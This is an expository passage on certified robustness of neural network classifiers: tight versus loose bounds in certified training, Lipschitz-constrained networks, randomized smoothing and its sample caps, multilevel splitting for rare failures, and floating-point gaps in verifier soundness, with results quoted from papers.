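A tighter bound ought to help, and in one sense it provably does. Suppose that one bound is never looser than another. Whatever weights give the best certified accuracy under the looser bound, the tighter one certifies at least as many images with the same weights, so its own best network is at least as good. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, prove this and then report the opposite in practice. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five bounds, using each for both training and certification:

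| Bound | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Tightness here means the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound. The most informative comparison is between hBox and intervals. hBox is provably tighter on every network, so its worse result can only mean that the optimiser failed to find weights that would do at least as well.

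Jovanović and colleagues trace the failure to two properties of the bounds. The first is that some bounds are discontinuous in the network's weights. Consider y = h + 1, where h = ReLU(s), s = x + w, x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is the weight being trained. The true minimum of y is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN bounds h below by either 0 or s, whichever gives the relaxation a smaller area. For w at or just below zero, it uses 0, and the lower bound on y is 1. For w just above zero, it uses s, and the lower bound on y is w. A tiny training step can therefore drop the bound from 1 to almost 0, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect the drop. The interval bound is 1 on both sides of zero.

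The other property is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly in δ. CROWN's bounds involve ratios of polynomials in δ, because the denominator of the slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights. The degree of these polynomials multiplies from layer to layer. For two inner layers of 100 units, the paper's formula gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. Functions of this kind tend to have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

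Each of the four tighter bounds has at least one of these defects, and intervals have neither. The explanation fits the results but doesn't predict their order. Zonotope bounds never jump, yet training with them produced a slightly worse network than training with CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one defect often made another worse, and none of the repaired versions did better than intervals.

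Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the optimisation but not the bounds. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. (Randomized smoothing, a different method, adds noise to the inputs.) The noise must be large enough to smooth the jumps without flattening the loss altogether. In one comparison, this raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-trained networks from 90.04% to 91.88%, compared with 91.23% for ordinary interval training. The lead over interval training is small, but it supports the view that the problem lay in the optimisation.

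### Mixing attacks with intervals

The method that the 2026 benchmarks use keeps the loose interval bound and gives it less weight. De Palma and colleagues call it MTL-IBP, where MTL stands for multi-task learning. Its loss is

(1 − α) · (loss at an adversarial input) + α · (IBP loss)

The first term is usually too low, because an attack may miss the worst input, and the second, the interval term, is too high. In the two-unit example, if the attack finds the worst input, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.59 and α = 0.01 gives 0.21, close to the true worst-case loss of 0.20. With α near zero, the interval term mainly keeps the network easy enough for a verifier to handle. Certification then requires branch and bound, because the intervals are too loose to prove most cases.

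On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached a standard accuracy of 80.11% and a certified accuracy of 63.24%, both higher than pure IBP's. The best values of α were between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 and around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective. De Palma and colleagues found that the better networks came from losses above the true worst case at 2/255 and below it at 8/255, so choosing α to match the worst-case loss as closely as possible did not give the best results.

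They also tuned their settings on the test images, as they say others in the field do. Each certificate is still a proof about its own image, but this tuning makes the percentages somewhat optimistic.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition. All have seven layers, and for each task there is a standard and a wider version. Ladner and colleagues give the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

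| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

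TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so 41% is far above guessing. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. A timeout counts against certified accuracy even though the network may well be robust on that image, which affects the comparison between the first two rows. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two and only harder to verify. The competition benchmark consists of 60 of these checks, chosen for their difficulty. Eighteen of them had already timed out at 1,000 seconds, which explains most of the 22 that α,β-CROWN left unsettled in the competition.

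At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39% for SortNet, a 2022 network with a standard accuracy of 54.84%. That certified accuracy is higher than the 35.49% figure. SortNet is robust because its architecture limits how fast the output can change.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

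Here F returns the vector of logits, and the double bars denote the Euclidean (L2) norm. Moving the input by some distance moves the logits by at most L times that distance.

A certified radius follows in a few lines. Let m be the margin, the winning logit minus the runner-up. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the winner and raise a rival by the same amount t. This reduces the difference between them by 2t, while the list of logits moves a distance of √(t² + t²) = √2 · t. The difference between the two can therefore change by at most √2 times the movement of the logits, and hence by at most √2 · L · ‖x − x′‖. As long as this is smaller than m, no rival can overtake the winner, so the answer stays the same within the radius

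r = m / (√2 · L)

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. Computing it takes one run of the network and one division, with no search, so it remains practical for large networks.

A good value of L is hard to find. The product of the layers' constants is always valid, where the constant of a ReLU layer is 1 and that of a layer of weighted sums is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. But this product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs the product is over a million, which makes the certified radius over a million times too small.

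Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They only rotate or reflect vectors, which preserves length, so each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and the product is 1 for any number of layers. Training them has been difficult because an ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality and restoring it takes a lot of computation. According to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million weights.

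LipNeXt scales to two billion parameters. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative). This exponential is always orthogonal, so the updated matrix is too. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

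Image classifiers also have to combine neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, a weighted sum that slides across the image. Hu and colleagues prove that, when edges wrap around, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. Instead of ReLU, LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which preserves the length of every vector.

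| Dataset | Weights | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
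| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

The gain is large at radius 1 on ImageNet, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy. It is much smaller at 36/255. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million weights and extra synthetic training images, had already reached 40.7% there, half a point below the larger network with under a twentieth of its weights. Increasing size alone doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million weights lowered certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic images from a diffusion model more than made up for the loss.

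These radii measure total L2 distance, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which limit the change at each input value. However, an L2 certificate also guarantees robustness to a smaller change at every value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to c moves the image by at most √3,072 · c, or about 55c. A certificate at 108/255 therefore covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per value. This gives the largest CIFAR-10 model a certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at just under 2/255, compared with 66.04% for the MTL-IBP network, though the largest model's standard accuracy is nine points higher. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, radius 1 covers only about 0.66/255 per value. Randomized smoothing can also certify networks of this size, but its certificates hold only with a stated confidence.

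### Whether certification must cost accuracy

A robust classifier has to ignore differences smaller than the radius, so it loses accuracy when the right answer depends on them. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and each input has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, and the second is always 0.05 times the label. A classifier that uses the sign of the second number is always right. Now suppose each number can change by up to 0.1. The inputs (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are then in each other's regions but have opposite labels, so a classifier that is robust at both must get one of them wrong. The best robust classifier uses the first number and is right 90% of the time.

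The argument works only if some inputs of different classes are close enough that the regions of radius ε around them overlap, since a classifier cannot give two answers for a point in the overlap. It fails when the classes are more than 2ε apart. This is probably the case for photographs at the radii used here, because pictures of different things seldom match to within a few grey levels at every pixel.

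When two classes are separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and certifiably robust on the data. Suppose that every member of class A is at least 2r from every member of class B, and let g(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2, where d(x, A) and d(x, B) are the distances from x to the nearest member of each class. Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so g has Lipschitz constant 1. Since g is at least r on A and at most −r on B, its sign classifies every member correctly with a certified radius of r. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and others that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function, including g, as closely as desired.

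These results establish that good networks exist, but not that such a network is of practical size or that training on a finite sample will find it, and g itself requires knowing every member of both classes. The evidence that training for certification lowers standard accuracy in practice comes from experiments. De Palma and colleagues saw standard accuracy fall steadily as α rose. The same two-billion-weight LipNeXt design had 16 points lower standard accuracy on ImageNet when trained for radius 1 instead of 36/255.

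Some of the accuracy lost in certified training was due to the methods used, since later methods improved both standard and certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP gained 12 points of standard accuracy and 7 of certified accuracy over pure IBP, and the 2026 networks added about 3 more to each. At 8/255, the standard accuracy of MTL-IBP networks rose from 53.35% to 57.19% between 2023 and 2026, but their certified accuracy rose only from 35.44% to 35.49%. SortNet had already passed 40% certified accuracy in 2022, so the MTL-IBP figure is not an upper limit.

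## Randomized smoothing and the probability of failure

The certificates described so far come from analysing a network's weights, and they get looser or slower to compute as networks grow, except for networks trained or built to be easy to certify. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the weights. It runs a classifier f on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. This vote defines a new classifier, g, and the certificate applies to g rather than f.

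The noise is Gaussian and independent at every input value, with standard deviation σ:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose that f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and any other class with probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g then returns A at every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

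R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and one rival gets the other 10% of the votes, the radius is 0.64. If the strongest rival gets only 5%, the radius is 0.73.

### Why noise gives a worst-case radius

Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know how f divides the old cloud among the classes and need to know how it divides the new one. Because the clouds overlap, the two divisions cannot be entirely different, and the proof bounds how far A's share could fall.

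Suppose an opponent designs f to give A as little of the new cloud as possible, while giving it at least a share pA of the old cloud. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is e^(δ·z/σ² + constant), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The opponent should therefore give A the points where this ratio is lowest. These points fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

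The opponent can't lower A's new share further by choosing a region other than the half-space. Let t be the ratio of new to old density at the boundary, and suppose the opponent removes from A a patch of the half-space with probability q in the old cloud. To keep A's old share from falling below pA, the opponent must add a patch from beyond the boundary with probability at least q in the old cloud. The removed patch has probability at most tq in the new cloud and the added patch has at least tq, so A's new share doesn't fall. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

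The rest is arithmetic along one line. Measured from x in the direction of δ and in units of σ, the old cloud is a standard normal distribution, and the new cloud is the same distribution shifted by ‖δ‖/σ. The opponent's half-space ends at Φ⁻¹(pA), so A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud. The same argument in reverse gives a rival at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Since Φ is increasing, A stays ahead as long as

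Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. In the example with pA = 0.9 and one rival, the worst case at distance 0.64 leaves A with exactly half the votes.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size and architecture, or a program that one can only query. Cohen and colleagues also show that R is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can certify, because for every δ longer than R, there is some f with the same shares for which g changes its answer. If f is a two-class linear classifier, g gives the same answers as f, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues construct an f for which g gives the same answer everywhere, but the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero.

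### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a realistic network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies (usually 100,000) and count the votes k for A.
3. Compute a lower bound p on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p is above ½, report A with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

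Step 2 needs fresh copies for the same reason that a model should be scored on a fresh test set. The formula in step 4 comes from setting pB to 1 − p, which assumes that one other class gets all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of those votes tend to go to one class, so this assumption makes little difference to the result.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the value p for which a count of k or more out of n would have probability exactly α. If the true pA were any lower, a count that high would be even less likely. Because the interval uses the exact binomial distribution, it stays tight near 1, where tightness matters most for smoothing. Suppose all 100,000 copies vote for A, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality would give p = 0.994 and a radius of 1.26. Clopper-Pearson solves pⁿ = α, which gives p = α^(1/n) = 0.99993 and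 a radius of 1.9.

That radius of 1.9 is also the most that 100,000 samples can certify at this σ, even if f returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The cap is 3.8σ for any σ. Raising it to 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, all voting for A, and raising it to 5σ takes about 24 million. Sampling error matters less at more ordinary vote shares. With 90% of the votes for A and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.45 from 200 samples, 0.56 from 1,000 and 0.63 from 100,000.

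The cap appears in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues. At σ = 0.5, g had a standard accuracy of 57% and a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. Doubling σ to 1 raised certified accuracy at radius 2 to 19%, but standard accuracy fell to 44% because more noise hides more of the image. At σ = 0.25, standard accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%.

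### What the confidence covers

The confidence parameter α bounds the probability of error over the noise drawn while certifying one image. With α = 0.001, the algorithm has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant. In a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average, with no way to tell which ones.

Cohen and colleagues give a correction for this. Applied to their 49% on ImageNet, it guarantees with 99% confidence that the true certified accuracy on the images they tested is at least 48.2%. The sample size is a larger source of uncertainty. They tested only 500 images, so the held-out bound gives a margin of 6.8 points when the result is extended to new images.

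The certificate also applies to an idealised g that takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, whereas a real system can use only finitely many. The prediction procedure in the 2019 paper abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, and returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. With 100 copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change g's answer but can make the vote nearly tied, so that the real system keeps abstaining.

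Certifying takes much longer than predicting. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. One sound way to save time is to use a confidence sequence, a bound that remains valid however often it is checked, so that sampling can stop as soon as the radius is large enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voracek's 2024 method of this kind cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds and certified almost the same share of images.

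### Small changes to every pixel

A Gaussian certificate, like LipNeXt's, covers an L2 ball. It therefore covers all changes of up to c at each of d input values only if its radius is at least √d · c. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the radius per value as σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)/√d. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388, so the radius of 0.64 from the example covers a change of only 0.42/255 per value, and the cap of 1.9 covers only 1.25/255. Certifying 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 12.2 and hence a σ of at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

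A better proof for Gaussian noise would not help, because the L2 ball is exactly the set that can be certified from the vote shares. Noise with a different shape might help, but the obvious candidates do worse. Hong and colleagues list one distribution whose formula for the radius per value does not contain d. But the noise itself grows with d, and when it is scaled down to σ = 0.5 at each pixel, pA = 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.00001 on ImageNet, compared with 0.0017 for Gaussian noise. The title of a 2020 paper by Blum and others, which Lin and colleagues cite, suggests that smoothing "might be unable" to certify this kind of robustness for high-dimensional images.

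High resolution is somewhat less damaging than the formula implies. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the noise averages out. Quadrupling the number of pixels along each side of an image makes √d four times as large, but σ can be roughly four times as large too.

The problem mostly disappears in low dimensions. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smooths a language model that reads a description of network traffic and decides whether it is an attack. Li adds noise only to the 14 to 27 numerical features that an attacker controls directly, then converts them to text. With 14 features, the factor is 3.7 instead of 388. On two of three datasets, Li certified 55% to 100% of samples at a radius large enough to cover a change of 0.05 in every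 such feature.

The compute needed to run a language model limited Li to 200 noisy copies per input, which caps the certified radius at 1.83σ, or 0.456 at σ = 0.25. The median certified radii ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96 across all noise levels, so the median at σ = 0.25 must have been almost at the cap. The small number of samples, rather than the model, therefore limited the radius at that noise level.

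### Classifiers that can see through noise

The theorem holds for every f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks don't. The usual remedy is to train f on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead denoised each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. The two models together count as f, so the theorem still applies.

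The method only has to match the noise levels. A diffusion model trains on images of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α is now a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise gets stronger. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise. Multiplying this by √α gives the right form if σ² = (1 − α)/α, so σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale corresponds to α = 0.8. The method then calls the denoiser once. Image generation normally takes many steps, but the extra steps lowered accuracy here, probably because they make the denoiser fill in details that the classifier would be better at judging.

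For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million. On 1,000 images, certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1. LipNeXt, whose certificates cannot fail by chance, reached 22.4% at radius 1. The denoiser helped less at large radii. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier smoothed network.

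On CIFAR-10, the method certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5 after fine-tuning. That radius covers every change of up to 2.3/255 per input value, so smoothing roughly matches the 66.04% that the best of the 2026 MTL-IBP networks reached at 2/255. Its standard accuracy is higher, at 91.2% compared with 83.5%, but it takes far more computation. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy images a second, so one certificate takes about two minutes and the full test set about two weeks on one graphics processor.

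More recent papers report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 that are higher still. The last two rows of this table come from the comparison by Lin and colleagues:

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% |
| Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
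| Uneven noise (Hong and colleagues) | 78.4% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin and colleagues) | 81.1% | 75.2% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The numbers in the last two rows are hard to accept as they stand. Hong and colleagues add different amounts of noise to different pixels, which turns the certified ball into an ellipsoid. The size of the largest ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise, so if some pixels get very little, the ellipsoid can have a large volume and still exclude a small change to those pixels. The paper also uses two metrics for the size of a region, so the row may not be comparable with the first two. If a network chooses the noise for each image, the inputs x and x + δ get different noise. The proof above does not allow this, and Hong and colleagues argue soundness for that case separately.

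Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, from April 2026, has a more basic problem. It replaces the network near x with a linear approximation, under which Gaussian noise on the input produces Gaussian logits. It then converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. The method quickly draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often A has the highest probability, computes the Clopper-Pearson bound and puts it into the radius formula. A CIFAR-10 certificate takes 0.7 seconds, and f needs no training on noise.

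But these samples come from the Dirichlet distribution rather than the network, so the Clopper-Pearson bound holds for that distribution, while the theorem needs the vote shares of f. Lin and colleagues bound the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the linear approximation's output, but not the difference between the linear approximation and the network. There is little reason to expect this second difference to be small, because a linear approximation is good for small changes, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

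Their own results suggest that the approximation fails. When they took the vote by sampling, on networks trained without noise, it was correct and certifiable on just 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius zero, worse than guessing. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave 85.4% for such a network. Since g is defined as the result of that vote, the higher figure can't be its certified accuracy. It can't plausibly describe the unsmoothed f either, because, as Carlini and colleagues note, ordinary classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attack at radius 0.5. The last row is an estimate under a linear approximation, and the best proven ImageNet results in the table are still those from 2022.

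### Failure under random noise

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove a worst-case guarantee. One can also ask how likely an error is when the input changes at random. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) define a score s(x) that is zero or more exactly when the network violates the desired property. For a digit classifier, s could be the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. They then choose a distribution for the altered input X, such as the uniform distribution over a perturbation set, and measure robustness by P(s(X) ≥ 0).

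This probability can be tiny although the perturbation set contains an adversarial example. Take a linear classifier of 784-pixel images in which every pixel has weight 1 or −1, and an image that it classifies correctly with a margin of 20. Each pixel may change by up to 0.1. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.026 against its weight lowers the margin by 20.4 and changes the answer, using about a quarter of the permitted change. If the changes are random, most of them cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, uniform random changes lower the margin by 20 or more with probability at most

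e^(−2 · 20² / (784 · 0.2²)) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹²

Testing a billion random alterations would almost certainly reveal no error, so a pA very close to 1 is weak evidence that f itself is robust at x. Smoothing therefore has to replace f with g to get a certificate.

Webb and colleagues accept that their measure is the wrong one when there is a capable attacker. They had in mind errors that arise by chance, such as those in a self-driving car. No network will be perfect, so the manufacturer has to decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. That rate depends heavily on the chosen distribution. Uniform noise is easy to sample, but it doesn't resemble the effect of rain or a dirty lens on a camera image.

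### Estimating rare failures

If failures are common enough, plain sampling with a Clopper-Pearson interval gives a rigorous answer. For a failure with probability 10⁻¹², one would need 10¹³ runs to see ten of them on average. Multilevel splitting, a method from 1950s particle physics that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and compute s for each.
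2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level or leaves the perturbation set.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level until the level reaches zero, where failures begin.

Each round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, except the last, which uses the share of copies that reached zero. A probability of 10⁻¹² therefore takes about twelve rounds to estimate. With 1,000 steps per copy, this requires about 120 million runs of the network. If there are no failures, the level may never reach zero, so the method stops and returns zero once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

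In their main experiment, Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds, and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172. Splitting also ran on an image classifier with about two million weights, where it agreed with plain sampling whenever failures were common enough for plain sampling to estimate their probability.

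Another experiment tracked a digit classifier's failures during certified training for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The training also made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. A certificate at 0.1 could not have revealed this increase.

Any failure that splitting finds is a counterexample, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that failures are absent or rare, and it comes with no confidence parameter. The estimate is unbiased only if the random steps spread the copies perfectly over the region above each level, which a finite number of steps does not guarantee. If the failures sit in a small pocket and the surrounding scores don't rise towards it, every copy may move elsewhere and miss them. Cohen and colleagues decided against using the technique for smoothing because it seemed to lack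 formal high-probability guarantees.

### Why exact probabilities are out of reach

Computing the failure probability exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The earlier reduction from 3-SAT turned a formula with v variables into a network whose output is 1 when the inputs, each 0 or 1, satisfy the formula. If a fair coin sets each input, the probability of this output is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵛ, so a program that computed the probability could also count the solutions. Complexity theorists call such counting problems #P-complete and believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy, as with formulas that have only two parts per clause.

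Sampling can estimate the probability to within, say, one percentage point on any network. Estimating it reliably to within a factor of two is harder, because such an estimate would distinguish a probability of zero from one of 2⁻ᵛ and thereby solve 3-SAT. Multilevel splitting is designed for this second kind of accuracy, so it must fail on some networks unless 3-SAT has a fast randomized algorithm.

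*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the 2024 paper mentioned earlier, uses branch and bound to prove lower and upper limits on the failure probability, which is practical for networks with few inputs. The two-unit network from the section on verifiers is small enough to work through by hand. Here its constant is changed to 1.5, so that y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, and y ≤ 0 counts as a failure. Both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. If the square of inputs is cut into 16 equal boxes, linear bounds prove that 12 of them contain no failures (apart from single points on an edge, which have probability zero), so the failure probability is at most 4/16, or 25%. Cutting each of the other four boxes into four gives 16 smaller boxes, each 1/64 of the square. The bounds prove that 8 of these consist entirely of failures and 4 contain none, leaving 4 undecided.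 The failure probability is therefore between 8/64 and 12/64, or 12.5% and 18.75%. The exact value is 9/64, about 14.1%.

These limits hold with certainty, unlike an estimate from samples, and dividing the input space further brings them as close together as needed. But dividing the input space is as impractical for a 784-pixel image as it was in ordinary verification. The method also can't stop at the first counterexample, because a probability depends on all of them.

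## Whether a certificate holds for the deployed program

The proofs about ReLU networks in the earlier sections treat a network as a function of real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proved holds for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if every such property holds for every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

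### The order of addition

Double precision, a standard format, has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not the whole number between them, so a computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. The result of adding three terms then depends on the order:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Single precision, which most networks use, has only 24 significant binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

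A layer's weighted sums can have thousands of terms. A graphics processor divides each sum among units that work in parallel. The order of addition affects rounding, and it can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together, or from one run to the next. A deployed network may therefore have several possible outputs for a single input, and a practically sound proof has to cover all of them.

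Carefully written verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This ensures that the bounds hold for exact arithmetic, but does not guarantee that they hold for the program. Suppose a verifier bounds the three-term sum above by adding in the second order. No step needs rounding, so it computes the range [1, 1], which contains the true sum. A program that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside that range.

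Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the program's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the program. If the order is unknown or varies, there is no such guarantee. A verifier could search for the order that gives the lowest result, but they suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find that order.

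They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and several older tools based on MILP or zonotopes, on a digit classifier they had altered so that its answers depended on where it ran. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the 100 test images. All eight verifiers detected the problem in the easiest of four tests, and all eight missed it in two others, one involving precision and one involving the order of addition. Four verifiers passed the remaining test, and Szász and colleagues attribute those passes to luck. In the hardest test, the harmful behaviour never appeared in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so the verifiers failed to rule out an execution that was possible but not observed.

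### Rounding in ordinary networks

These results are most relevant to a buyer who doesn't trust a network's supplier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the best evidence for networks that nobody has tampered with. It examines a certifier that compares the margin between logits with a Lipschitz constant times the radius. The certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions, so all the rounding occurs in the network.

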